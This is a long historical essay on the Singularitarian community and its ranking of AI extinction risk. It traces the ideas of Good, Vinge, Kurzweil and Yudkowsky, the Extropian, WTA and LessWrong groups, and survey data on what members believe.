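# The Singularitarian Community and Its Priorities on AI Risk

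## What a Singularitarian is

A Singularitarian expects technology to create greater-than-human intelligence, an event called the Singularity, and acts to shape that event. The term came into use in the 1990s among transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. A small community formed out of their mailing lists. It worried about the dangers of advanced AI well before most computer scientists did, and it helped found the field now known as AI safety. Many of its members came to rank human extinction by AI above every other problem. Critics reply that this ranking owes more to the community's unusual beliefs than to the state of the world. Both "Singularity" and "Singularitarian" need defining first, because people have used each in three senses.

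### Good and Vinge

The underlying argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Most writers now call the result a superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

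Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He began his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, then added that people would benefit only if the machine were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writing on the subject has the same mix of urgency and caution.

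Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its present name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that "the human era" would end shortly after. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it could arise: computers that "wake up", computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He chose the word "singularity" for the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

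Vinge thought Good had not pursued the disturbing consequences of such a machine. It would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and Vinge listed physical extinction among the possible results. He also doubted that anyone could prevent its creation. He argued that each advance in automation brings so much military and economic advantage that a country which bans it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. But he thought that people, as the initiators, have some freedom to set the starting conditions. Some readers accepted both claims and saw a reason to start working on those conditions.

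### Three meanings of one word

The metaphor predates Vinge. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann remarked, in a conversation that a colleague later paraphrased, that accelerating progress seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann was talking about ordinary progress, and insisted that there is no Singularity without superhuman minds. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose books made the idea famous, took the same remark as support for his view that the Singularity is mainly about acceleration.

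Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught AI theorist who became the community's central writer, tried to clear this up in a 2007 post for the Singularity Institute, which he had co-founded in 2000 and which is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He distinguished three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The first is Good's intelligence explosion, whose core claim is that smarter minds build still smarter minds in a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If the average were 0.9, one improvement would lead to a total of ten (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) and the process would die out, whereas at 1.1 it would grow until it met a physical limit.

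In an early version of the argument, Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* describes an AI that designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and then designs the next doubling in half the time. If the first design takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, and the total never passes two years no matter how many doublings follow. In theory, the AI's speed becomes infinite at the two-year mark, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense, like the value of 1/x as x approaches zero. But designing chips faster does not by itself speed up their manufacture. Current research addresses this problem. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three cases: one that needs only better software, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that also needs AI to speed up chip production. The third has the longest delays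 because new plants have to be built.

Vinge himself used "Singularity" to mean an event horizon, the point past which prediction fails. The core claim is that a world with smarter-than-human minds would differ in kind from ours. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about such a world, since predicting the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue would require playing as well as it does. This seems too strong, because a weak player who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict who will win.

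The remaining sense is steadily accelerating change. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that human life is irreversibly transformed. He estimated that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring something like 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Growth of that kind never becomes infinite, and Kurzweil acknowledged later in the book that the mathematics contains no rupture and that the break exists only from the standpoint of people who have not yet merged with their technology. He nonetheless predicted that the Singularity would arrive in 2045. According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his reasoning by the forecasting group AI Impacts,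 the date seems to rest largely on extrapolating hardware trends, combined with a guess about how much computation it would take to disrupt society.

Yudkowsky's point was that the core claims support one another while the strong claims collide. Anyone who extends today's hardware curve to 2099, straight past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, has denied that the period is unpredictable and has also denied that progress will jump once faster minds take over the work. Kurzweil's version won the public all the same. George Dvorsky complained in 2010, writing for the IEET, that fame had given Kurzweil an "unwarranted ownership" of the term. (The IEET is a think tank associated with technoprogressives, left-wing transhumanists who want politics to regulate new technology and spread its benefits.)

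In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) thought that the sense of "Singularity" a believer has in mind should make little difference to what they do. That is plausible only for someone who already thinks that the event will be good and that sooner is better. If the outcome is in doubt, the difference matters, because steady acceleration leaves time to notice and correct mistakes, whereas an intelligence explosion may leave none. The community's fear of extinction has drawn mainly on that possibility.

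### From believer to activist to reflective individual

Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991. He was one of the Extropians, the libertarian transhumanists who gathered around Max More's magazine *Extropy* from the late 1980s and around his Extropy Institute and its mailing list from the early 1990s. Extropians liked inventing words and new names for themselves. The Observer (1995) reported on their private dictionary and self-chosen names (Max More was originally Max O'Connor) and listed Plus among the notable members. Plus used "Singularitarian" to mean someone who believed in the concept of a Singularity. The word did not become popular immediately. When More (2001) posted a revised lexicon to the list, he included "Singularity", credited to Vinge, and mentioned "singularitarian" as one of the obvious words he had not yet added.

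By then Yudkowsky, who wanted to build a movement, had taken over the word "Singularitarian". According to his recollection, recorded in an Alignment Forum entry, he asked Plus for the word and Plus let him have it. In March 1999 he launched a restricted mailing list. Its announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, described people interested in bringing the Singularity about "as fast as possible", and ruled out futuristic debate in favour of specific efforts and immediate choices.

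Yudkowsky formally redefined the term in 2000. He objected that an older definition, on which a Singularitarian advocates the idea that progress will cause a singularity, described only a believer. In his version, a Singularitarian thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and works to that end". He treated this as a matter of degree. Someone who helps when a chance turns up is a quarter of the way to being a Singularitarian, someone who looks for chances is halfway there, and someone who does full-scale planning to create them is 80% of the way. His other principles covered the means to be used and sharing the outcome with all of humanity, but the key word was "act". Worley's FAQ also notes that a person can expect the Singularity without being a Singularitarian.

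Kurzweil changed the word's meaning again in 2005. *The Six Epochs* defines a Singularitarian as someone who understands the Singularity and "has reflected on its implications for his or her own life", which does not require working for a cause. A man who changes his diet in the hope of living until 2045 therefore meets Kurzweil's definition but not Yudkowsky's. An engineer who works day and night to build a superintelligence, without considering what it will mean for her own life, meets only Yudkowsky's.

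After that, people used the word more loosely. *Singularitarianism*, a LessWrong reference entry by steven0461, Trenor and Sotala, last revised in 2013, notes that some people had come to use it for anyone who predicts a Singularity, which is roughly what Plus had first meant by it. The entry also records a suggestion from Yudkowsky, possibly a joke, that those who kept to the activist sense should call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

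In the workable sense, a Singularitarian expects a Singularity and acts to shape it, whether by hastening it, steering it or trying to stop it. This sense doesn't require enthusiasm. None of the three definitions quite fits the people whose priorities are in dispute. Yudkowsky's excludes anyone who thinks superintelligence would be a disaster, as Yudkowsky later came to think. Plus's covers anyone with an opinion about the future, and Kurzweil's concerns private life.

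### Who holds these concerns now

Few people use the label today. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* is by someone who prints "singularitarian" on his business card and hopes that others will become comfortable with the word. The stance concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with at least the common sense and general knowledge of a human. It holds that such AI is possible, could arrive within a few decades, would fundamentally change human existence, would be very hard to control, and could have terrible or wonderful results. Many AI safety researchers would agree with all of this but would not call themselves singularitarians.

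Several younger communities took up these concerns instead. The rationalists, who formed around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, are devoted to better reasoning and much concerned with AI. Yudkowsky was a founding figure there, and much of the early agenda came from his idea of "Friendly AI", a superintelligence designed so that its goals are good for humanity. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to decide where money and work do the most good. Some of them are longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority because most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet. Longtermists give special weight to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Examples include a superintelligence with the wrong goals, engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

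These groups are distinct, though they share members, donors and reading lists, and some critics group them together under the acronym TESCREAL. An effective altruist may donate only to malaria prevention and think talk of superintelligence is silly. A longtermist may work on pandemics, and a transhumanist may care only about ageing. A machine-learning researcher may worry about losing control of AI systems after watching them misbehave in tests, without having read Vinge or wanting to live forever.

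### What a charge of distortion must show

To say that Singularitarian beliefs distort the community's priorities is to make three claims at once, and each can fail separately.

A critic of a Singularitarian commitment first has to show that the members in question hold it. It is easy to wrongly attribute a startling sentence from 2000 to someone who joined in 2020. The more striking the belief, such as immortality or uploading minds to computers, the more important it is to ask how many people hold it and whether those people make the decisions.

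The commitment must also change what they prioritise. In the early days it did, at least on paper. Worley told readers that Singularitarians work only on the technologies that lead to the Singularity, and leave other advances to become moot or to come quickly afterwards. If that is right, almost any other project can wait. But a person may hold such a belief without acting on it, or may have reached the same priorities for other reasons. It is therefore useful to ask whether a donor or researcher would have chosen differently without the belief.

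Finally, the change must be a mistake to count as a distortion. Belief in germs changed how surgeons worked, but it didn't distort their work. The critic therefore needs a standard by which the new ranking is worse than the old. A factual objection might be that members badly overrate the chance of an intelligence explosion, which would make their ranking wrong even by their own values. A moral objection might be that people alive now have claims that no number of future lives can outweigh. The two objections need different evidence, and a critic who confuses them can seem to have proved more than either supports.

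Much of the criticism concerns where belief in the Singularity came from. Some critics trace it to millennialism, the expectation that the present world will soon end and a perfect one replace it. Others trace it to science fiction, or to older and uglier ideas about improving the human race. Even if all these histories are correct, they don't show that the belief is false. To conclude that it is would be the genetic fallacy, the error of treating a belief's origin as if it settled whether the belief is true. For example, H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, which the physicist Leo Szilard read in 1932, the year before he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The novel had no bearing on whether a chain reaction would work, which depended on how neutrons behave.

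The origins of a belief still matter. If people believe in the Singularity because they are afraid of dying, and would have believed in it whatever the evidence, then their confidence and their numbers give an outsider no reason to agree. The outsider has to check the arguments, which may be good or bad. A historical record of who believed what, and when they changed their plans, can also help show whether people would have had different priorities without the belief, but it cannot show that their priorities are wrong.

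## How the community formed, from the Extropians to LessWrong

The community grew out of the Extropians' mailing list through a series of departures. Each time, some members found fault with the existing group and started another with its own rules about who could join and what to discuss. Those rules helped determine who was still taking part when the community settled its priorities.

### The Extropians

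Max More was an Oxford graduate who had helped bring cryonics to England (freezing the dead in the hope that later technology can revive them). He moved to Los Angeles in the late 1980s for a doctorate in philosophy. There he and another graduate student, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy*, named for the opposite of entropy. According to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the website of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the first issue came out in 1988 in fifty copies. It covered life extension, machine intelligence, space exploration, alternative social systems and the uploading of minds to computers.

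The mailing list followed in 1991. James Hughes wrote in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002) that it had drawn thousands of subscribers in a decade, most of whom had never met another Extropian, though small groups gathered in California, Boston and Washington. Hughes is a sociologist on the left of the movement who later ran a rival organisation. His loyalties matter because much of the history of these years depends on his account.

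More and Morrow set up the Extropy Institute in 1992, and two years later it held its first conference, in Sunnyvale, California. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote, on how robots would inevitably supersede human beings. A journalist from *Wired* attended, and his article made the group much better known. The institute lists further conferences in 1995, 1997, 1999 and 2001, then an online summit in 2004. It closed in 2006, declaring its mission essentially complete.

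The Extropians' politics were radically libertarian from the start. In 1991 their magazine carried an essay by Morrow on "privately produced law", an idea from anarcho-capitalism, which would replace the state with competing private firms. One of More's five Extropian Principles was "spontaneous order", the belief that free exchange produces order without anyone directing it. McClellan (1995) reported in *The Tomorrow People* that the Extropians wanted to privatise the oceans and the air.

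The Observer described Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, as the Extropians' leading thinker. Hanson wanted to speed up the growth of knowledge with "idea futures", a market in which people bet on disputed claims. If a contract that pays a dollar when a claim proves true sells for thirty cents, traders are in effect giving the claim a 30% chance. Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky were also part of Extropian circles, and all three later wrote about the dangers of AI.

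The Extropians were relaxed about danger, and "dynamic optimism" was another of their five principles. Hughes recalls that when someone on the list brought up the catastrophic potential of a new technology, others generally replied that the problem was easy to fix or that the rewards justified the risk. Some did not see the replacement of humanity as a loss. Moravec, who sat on the Extropian board, was asked what the rise of the robots would mean for society. He answered that unhappy lives and horrible deaths were as old as life on Earth, and that "what really matters in the long run is what's left over". A group like this attracts people who enjoy large speculations and trust both technology and markets, and it is an odd origin for a movement against extinction.

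Max More softened the Extropian principles in 2000. He replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society" and argued that Extropian ideas were compatible with several kinds of liberal society. But in a 2002 poll of the mailing list, 56% still called themselves libertarians or anarchists.

### The World Transhumanist Association

By the late 1990s, some people liked transhumanist ideas but could not stand the Extropians. Hughes describes a mailing list full of abuse for anyone with different views, and says that some women left it, citing an adolescent and hyper-masculine style of argument. The Europeans in particular disliked anarcho-capitalism. One transhumanist who reviewed a European meeting in 1999 was pleased that "a bleeding heart humanist socialist" had opened the programme, and thought this made the discussion more refined.

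Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, and David Pearce, a British utilitarian, founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) to make room for such people. The founding is usually dated to 1998, though Hughes puts it in 1997. They wanted a wider range of politics than the Extropians tolerated. They also wanted academic respectability, so they started a journal and worked to have transhumanism recognised as an academic discipline. Leading Extropians, including More, helped with the founding documents, but Hughes thinks Bostrom, Sandberg, Pearce and the feminist Kathryn Aegis influenced the text most.

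The first draft of their Transhumanist Declaration appeared in 1999. It defends the right to enhance one's own mind and body, a position the Extropians shared. It also calls for systematic research into the long-term consequences of new technology and for a social order in which people can carry out responsible decisions. It warns that needless prohibitions could deprive humanity of the benefits of technology, but that it would be equally tragic if a disaster or war involving advanced technologies drove intelligent life extinct. The academic and politically mixed branch of the movement thus addressed extinction in its founding document, in the same year that the Singularitarians were organising to bring about the Singularity sooner.

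### The charter of the Singularitarian list

Yudkowsky's complaints about the Extropians had nothing to do with politics or manners. He admired their list, which at its height he thought was a group of "extremely intelligent people throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". But in *LIST*, his announcement of a separate list for Singularitarians, he repeated three common criticisms. There was too little discussion of what to do now, nobody taking part had the resources to do anything, and too many of the posts were poor. He sent the announcement on 5 April 1999 and asked people not to post until the 11th. (The charter has the list opening on "March 11th", which must be a slip.)

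Yudkowsky's remedy was to approve each member himself. Anyone he did not already know had to send a proposed first post, some evidence of their value to the list, or a description of their background and resources. He offered membership to people with "time, brains, influence, or money", and openly set different standards according to supply and demand. Singularitarians already had plenty of brains but little money, so an enthusiast with nothing scarce to offer would face the strictest tests of intelligence, manners and relevance, whereas "any random millionaire" who thought he might be interested could join. Yudkowsky's first priority was an environment that could attract internet tycoons, AI researchers and science-fiction authors. He hoped the enthusiasts would learn some pragmatism from the tycoons and pass on some of their own dedication.

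The posting rules were designed to avoid wasting such people's time. Most posts were to be announcements. A member could publish an article, another could respond, and the author could answer, but any further argument had to go back to the Extropians or wait a week and take the form of a new article. Suitable topics included business plans, web hosting, how to handle interviews, and where to get a brain scan. Members could object to errors of logic or fact in one another's posts, preferably naming the fallacy. Nobody could write that "Singularitarians" as a body held an opinion unless a vote had shown at least 80% support for it.

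Yudkowsky also told members not to discuss philosophy, ethics and morality, techniques of personal improvement, whether a future is desirable in principle, or any question that did not bear on an immediate choice. A member could still briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal for immediate action, or recommend popularising a moral principle. Yudkowsky called the excluded questions "entirely legitimate" and referred them, too, to the Extropians.

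Many sensible working groups have rules like these. A committee building a hospital does not debate at every meeting whether hospitals should exist. But that committee has a settled public purpose and answers to someone else. The Singularitarians proposed to change life for everyone on Earth, and hardly anyone outside the group knew of the plan.

Such rules could make agreement inside a group look like evidence for the shared belief, when it is partly a result of the admission policy. People who doubt that the Singularity would be good have little reason to apply, and members who develop doubts after joining have to take them to another list, which the people making the plans may not be reading. However, Yudkowsky's clause about millionaires relaxed the requirement of dedication only for people with scarce resources, so a rich sceptic had a better chance of getting in than a poor one, though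 a group that hopes for somebody's money has a reason not to argue with him.

The charter was written a week before the list opened, so it can't show whether the rules had these effects. Finding out would require knowing whom Yudkowsky turned away, which posts he objected to, and how many members kept arguing about ethics on the Extropians' list, where many of them presumably stayed. The charter's provisions for enforcement were modest. Established members could go beyond the topic list, and Yudkowsky disclaimed any authority over other Singularitarians.

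Later events count against the simplest version of the charge. Within a few years Yudkowsky had made an ethical question, what goals a superintelligence should have, his main subject, and he eventually came to oppose building one at all. If the rules were supposed to protect the belief that the Singularity is desirable, they did not do so for Yudkowsky, who wrote them. He still believed that superintelligence matters more than almost anything else, but he had believed this before he wrote the charter, so the charter cannot explain it. A person might also believe it because the arguments are good.

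### The Singularity Institute and its Summits

On January 1, 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) announced a long document called "The Plan to Singularity" in *SITE*. He proposed to use open-source AI development to start an AI industry, and hoped to reach the Singularity by 2010. The table of contents suggests his concerns at the time. By far the longest chapter is about what to do if nanotechnology comes first. Others deal with blocking patents, spreading the right ideas, and whether volunteers are good or bad. None of the headings mentions what the AI's goals should be.

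One of the chapters was about starting a Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky carried out that part of the plan the same year. With money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up the development of AI, an aim it later reversed. The institute's focus was as narrow as that of the 1999 list. He also started SL4, a mailing list named after the highest level on his scale of "future shock". Level zero is the technology that most people already live with, and level four includes the Singularity and minds far beyond the human. Yudkowsky thought that people could usually cope with ideas one level above what they were used to, but that ideas much further up only frightened them. SL4 was for people who were no longer frightened by level-four ideas. Discussion was quicker because nobody had to defend the basic premise, but the list left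 out the people most likely to attack it.

The institute became more open after it moved to Silicon Valley in 2005. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel launched the Singularity Summit at Stanford in 2006, and it ran every year until 2012, in the San Francisco Bay Area or New York. The organisers invited people who disagreed with them. The speakers at Stanford included Bill McKibben, an environmentalist who had written a book against re-engineering human beings, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Hughes and the roboticist Rodney Brooks spoke in 2007. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Daniel Kahneman, Steven Pinker and Melanie Mitchell were on the programme in 2012.

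The institute recruited new workers through a fellows programme started by Michael Vassar, its president from 2009. The programme brought in people full time, most of them graduate students, to write papers and software and to learn skills. It favoured people young enough to change their careers. The Summits could introduce well-known scientists to the institute's questions, but an invitation to speak did not in itself give them a say in what the institute did next.

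### The contest for the WTA's board

The WTA had meanwhile remained politically mixed, though this caused conflict. Hughes became its executive director in 2004. He had belonged to the Democratic Socialists of America since 1980, and libertarians accused him of turning the WTA into a socialist organisation. One of them, Simon Young, briefly tried to set up a libertarian rival. In *Politics of the WTA*, Hughes (2006) replied with two member polls in which libertarians of all kinds outnumbered socialists and the left as a whole made up less than 40%. Later that year he resigned as director to put more effort into the IEET, the technoprogressive think tank he had founded with Bostrom, but stayed on as secretary of the board (*Leadership changes at the WTA*, 2006).

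By January 2009 the association was calling itself Humanity+. According to Hughes's later account, libertarians and Singularitarians campaigned that year to take over its board. They pushed out the left and brought in allies such as Patri Friedman, a leader of the movement to build independent cities at sea. He says they then came to dominate organised transhumanism with Thiel's backing. If that is right, the Singularitarians took control of the only large organisation in which other kinds of transhumanist had an equal voice. But Hughes was on the losing side, and documents from the time give a milder account.

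Any dues-paying member could stand and vote in the election, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *January 2009 Humanity+ (WTA) Board Elections* (2008), a notice to the association's own members, who could vote because their group was an affiliate. The five candidates with the most votes would serve two years and the runners-up one. Eight people won seats, according to the association's *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009). Friedman won only a one-year term, which meant that he had finished outside the top five. The IEET counted four of the eight (Goertzel, George Dvorsky, Mike LaTorra and Mike Treder) as its own. The left would have been unlikely to win half the seats if it had just lost control.

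Hughes did not leave at once either. In August he was still sending out the organisation's press releases, one of which Clement forwarded to the Extropians' list in *Alex Lightman Appointed Executive Director of Humanity+* (2009). In October, nine months after the vote, Hughes wrote in the IEET's *Stefano Vaj and the Complicated Politics of Italian Transhumanism* (2009) that Humanity+ had always included progressives, libertarians and conservatives and still did. In that article he went over the old fights with the libertarians but did not mention a takeover.

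The real break came in January 2010, when IEET (2010) announced that Bostrom, Hughes, Dvorsky and Treder were "stepping down" after eight years of service. Goertzel and LaTorra would remain, with Goertzel as chair. One reader commented that it looked like a formal "divorce" between IEET and Humanity+, and hoped that Humanity+ would now return to "radical and visionary futurism". The announcement's mild wording does not refute Hughes's account, since people who lose a struggle over a board often leave politely.

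The winners' version is harder to find, though they had discontent to draw on. In Fight Aging!'s *Humanity+ Board Elections Underway* (2009), a life-extension blogger who was not a candidate complained that the organisation had become middle-of-the-road and too interested in policy and government, and favoured "suitably outrageous extremes" and freedom.

Vassar was a candidate in the election that followed the departures. In his statement, included in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Candidates for the 2010-2012 Humanity+ Board of Directors seats* (2010), he said he had raised over $150,000 for the 2007 Summit and made the 2009 Summit the largest transhumanist conference up to then. He did not side with the left or the right, and hoped to help members understand one another's views. Another candidate, Joel Pitt, had worked on AI software with funding from the Singularity Institute.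 LittleSis, a crowd-sourced database, lists Vassar as having held a position at Humanity+ but gives no dates.

Control of Humanity+ seems to have shifted over two elections rather than in a single coup. There may still have been an organised campaign. The electorate was so small that a few friends who paid their dues in time could have changed the result, and only the vote totals and membership records would settle the question. The two sides also overlapped more than Hughes's account suggests. Goertzel was affiliated with the IEET and spoke regularly at the Singularity Summits. Natasha Vita-More, who stood in 2010, was an IEET fellow, a former president of the Extropy Institute and an adviser to Singularity University, a business-minded school that Kurzweil had co-founded.

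Even if Hughes's account is right, the contest probably had little effect on how the community ranked AI. By 2009 Bostrom was studying catastrophic risks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and most of the arguments about superintelligence had moved to two blogs.

### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Hanson, one of the Extropians, started Overcoming Bias in 2006 as a group blog on why people believe false things and how they might stop. Yudkowsky, its other main author, wrote there almost daily for about two years on probability, psychology, evolution, quantum physics and AI, and readers came to call the collected posts "the Sequences". He had concluded that he could not get far in explaining the danger of AI while his listeners kept making the same mistakes in reasoning, so he tried to correct those first.

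Vassar's candidate statement illustrates the resulting outlook. He wrote that people "cannot disagree about matters of fact" when they are honest and rational and each knows this about the others. This is a loose version of a theorem the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976. If two people start with the same prior probabilities and update them correctly on different private evidence, their resulting estimates must be equal if those estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each person knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

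Vassar left out the theorem's assumption of a shared starting point, which real people may not have. He also applied the idea to values, which the theorem doesn't cover, and suggested that people should be far from confident that they disagree about those either. He wanted groups to hold their members to explicit norms of reasoning. In such a group, lasting disagreement suggests that somebody is reasoning badly. This can lead people to look for their own errors, or pressure a newcomer to agree with the most respected members.

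In early 2009 Yudkowsky moved his writing to a new site, LessWrong, where anyone could register and post, and readers voted contributions up or down. Philosophy was the main subject, and for the first couple of months users were asked not to discuss AI or the Singularity so that those subjects would not take over. Ten years earlier he had vetted every member of a list about reaching the Singularity and had sent philosophy elsewhere. The one habit that carried over directly from the 1999 charter was identifying errors in other people's reasoning by name.

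LessWrong therefore drew a different kind of reader, who liked long arguments about how to think and would accept a strange conclusion if the steps seemed sound. Such readers didn't need to care about living forever or to have heard of the Extropians. A critic could call the site a recruiting device, because people who worked through the Sequences to learn about probability also met Yudkowsky's views on AI. But it was also the most open forum the community had yet had. A stranger could write a post calling the whole idea nonsense, and the regulars would often answer at length. However, existing readers voted up what they found well argued, and many of them had learned from Yudkowsky what a good argument looks like.

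In December 2012 the Singularity Institute sold its name, web domain and the Singularity Summit to Singularity University. The next month the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

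## Who the members are and what they believe

The people named so far wrote manifestos, founded institutes or stood for election, but their readers and followers left fewer documents, and most of the evidence about them comes from questionnaires. Nobody has surveyed Singularitarians specifically, because no list of them exists. The nearest substitutes are surveys of transhumanists from the 2000s and early 2010s, and later surveys of rationalists and effective altruists. These are good enough to test two common generalisations, that the members are libertarians and that they all hold the same beliefs.

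### The World Transhumanist Association's polls

The WTA polled its members three times. In 2006 Hughes dated the first two polls to 2003 and 2005, but *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes 2007) dates them to 2004 and 2005. The first poll more likely took place in 2003, because the file name of the original report contains "03". The third poll took place in 2007, and the association released the results in January 2008.

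More than 1,100 members answered the first two polls. Unlike most later surveys, these sampled a defined population, an association with about 5,000 members by 2007. Members chose whether to answer, but Hughes thought those who did roughly matched the membership, 45% of whom lived in the United States.

Hughes counted 23% of respondents as libertarians in the first poll and 22% in the second, including the 6% or 7% who called themselves European Liberals. The left as a whole made up 35% and then 38%. Those who said they were not political and those who favoured some future political system were together about as numerous as the libertarians.

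Hughes also wanted ten statements that people could use to find out whether they were transhumanists. In 2005, 95% of members agreed that people have a right to use technology to extend their abilities, and 92% thought it would be good if people could become many times more intelligent. About 80% welcomed lives of hundreds of years, and 78% would consider having their minds uploaded if that were the only way to remain conscious. Overall, 96% agreed with at least half of the ten statements, but this result is partly circular because Hughes had picked the statements that drew the most agreement. None of the ten mentions the Singularity or any danger from AI.

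Members were much more divided about sudden change. In the third poll, almost a third predicted that new technologies would cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040", according to *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008), which was written for a group critical of human enhancement. Reynolds took "cataclysmic" to mean harmful, and concluded that a large minority were happy to promote technologies they expected to have terrible results. Only 46% agreed that humans and posthumans could coexist in one society, from which Reynolds inferred that a majority foresaw serious conflict. Neither inference is reliable, because a cataclysm can be any great upheaval, including one that a person hopes for, and someone who doesn't agree that coexistence is possible may not know.

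### The Terasem and IEET surveys

In July 2012 the transhumanist organisation Terasem Movement funded a 49-question online survey, which 818 people answered in just over a week. According to Pellissier's *Transhumanists* (2012), two well-connected transhumanists sent the link to thousands of followers on social media, and one website made it a feature article. The editor of another site refused to link to it because of concerns about privacy and method. The survey therefore describes an online following rather than the membership of any organisation. More than half of the respondents were under 30, and 56% had a degree.

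For the next 50 to 100 years, 56.5% of respondents predicted accelerating progress followed by the Singularity, about a quarter predicted slow progress, and fewer than 4% predicted human extinction. Their most popular ambitions were brain enhancement and good health (85% each) and radical life extension (80%). Fewer chose ending war (69%) or ending social inequity (61%). The three transhumanists they most admired were Stephen Hawking, Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Michio Kaku, with Yudkowsky outside the top three.

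The IEET's 2013 survey of its own audience comes closest to a survey of Singularitarians, because it asked about support for Singularitarianism by name. More than 400 people responded, and 48% called themselves technoprogressives, so the sample leans left. *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (Hughes, 2013) reports that almost half of the respondents supported both transhumanism and Singularitarianism to some extent, a quarter supported only transhumanism, and a third supported neither. These rounded figures imply that almost nobody supported Singularitarianism alone, which fits the movement's origins in transhumanism. However, a third of the transhumanists were hostile or indifferent to Singularitarianism.

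Hughes found that the belief that best distinguished supporters of Singularitarianism was that emerging technologies would cause abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide change by 2050. Yet only 52% of supporters agreed with it, compared with 31% of everyone else. Some of the remaining supporters may have expected the Singularity after 2050, had Kurzweil's steady acceleration in mind, or disliked the word "cataclysmic". Hughes concluded that it was unclear what supporters meant by the Singularity, or even whether they all thought it would be good. A critic who assumes that all supporters expected a sudden, imminent transformation would be wrong about many of them.

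### LessWrong's readers

LessWrong has surveyed its users since 2009. The 2024 results came out in March 2025, according to the site's index page, *Surveys*. The number of respondents has varied greatly. *2022 Survey Results* lists 3,083 in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 186 in 2022. The 2024 survey had 279.

Their average age was 32, and about half lived in the United States. About 70% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 58% worked or studied in computing, including 15% in AI. Liberals were the largest political group (36%), followed by libertarians (28%) and social democrats (18%). Only 5% called themselves conservatives. Most (62%) leaned towards consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results.

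Respondents estimated the probability of a global catastrophe, usually defined in the census as one that kills more than 90% of humanity before 2100. The median answer was 30% and the mean was 39%, with the middle half of answers between 10% and 65%. The median date given for the Singularity was 2040, with the middle half of answers between 2032 and 2060.

Respondents were less committed to the community's more exotic projects than its reputation might suggest. Only 5% had signed up for cryonics or were finishing the paperwork, and 30% did not want to sign up. When asked whether they belonged to the AI alignment community, which tries to make advanced AI pursue the goals its designers intend, 24% said yes, 29% said "sorta" and 47% said no.

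The LessWrong respondents are also unusually active on the site. More than a quarter had written a post that reached its front page, which can't be true of LessWrong's users in general. A larger sample comes from Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that many rationalists read. *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 participants. Asked whether they identified as rationalists or "Less Wrongers", 13% said yes, 44% said "sorta" and 44% said no. Rationalists are therefore about an eighth of the blog's respondents, or more than half if "sorta" counts as yes. In 2022, 48% of LessWrong's respondents had also taken that year's Astral Codex Ten survey, so agreement between the two surveys is weaker confirmation than it would be if the samples were independent.

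### Effective altruists and their causes

The 2024 EA Survey had 2,078 respondents. Their average age was 32, and almost 30% had attended a university ranked in the world's top 25. 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 12% in the centre and less than 5% on the right, while 7% were libertarians. The survey left out religion that year to save space.

*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, reports how about 1,850 respondents rated the share of the effective altruism movement's resources that each cause should get. AI risk and global health and poverty were level on average, and around 70% of respondents rated each a top or near-top priority. Respondents could name more than one top priority; 35% gave AI risk that rating and 30% gave it to global health. Global health had been clearly ahead in 2015. Since 2022, only the ratings for AI risk and animal welfare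 have risen.

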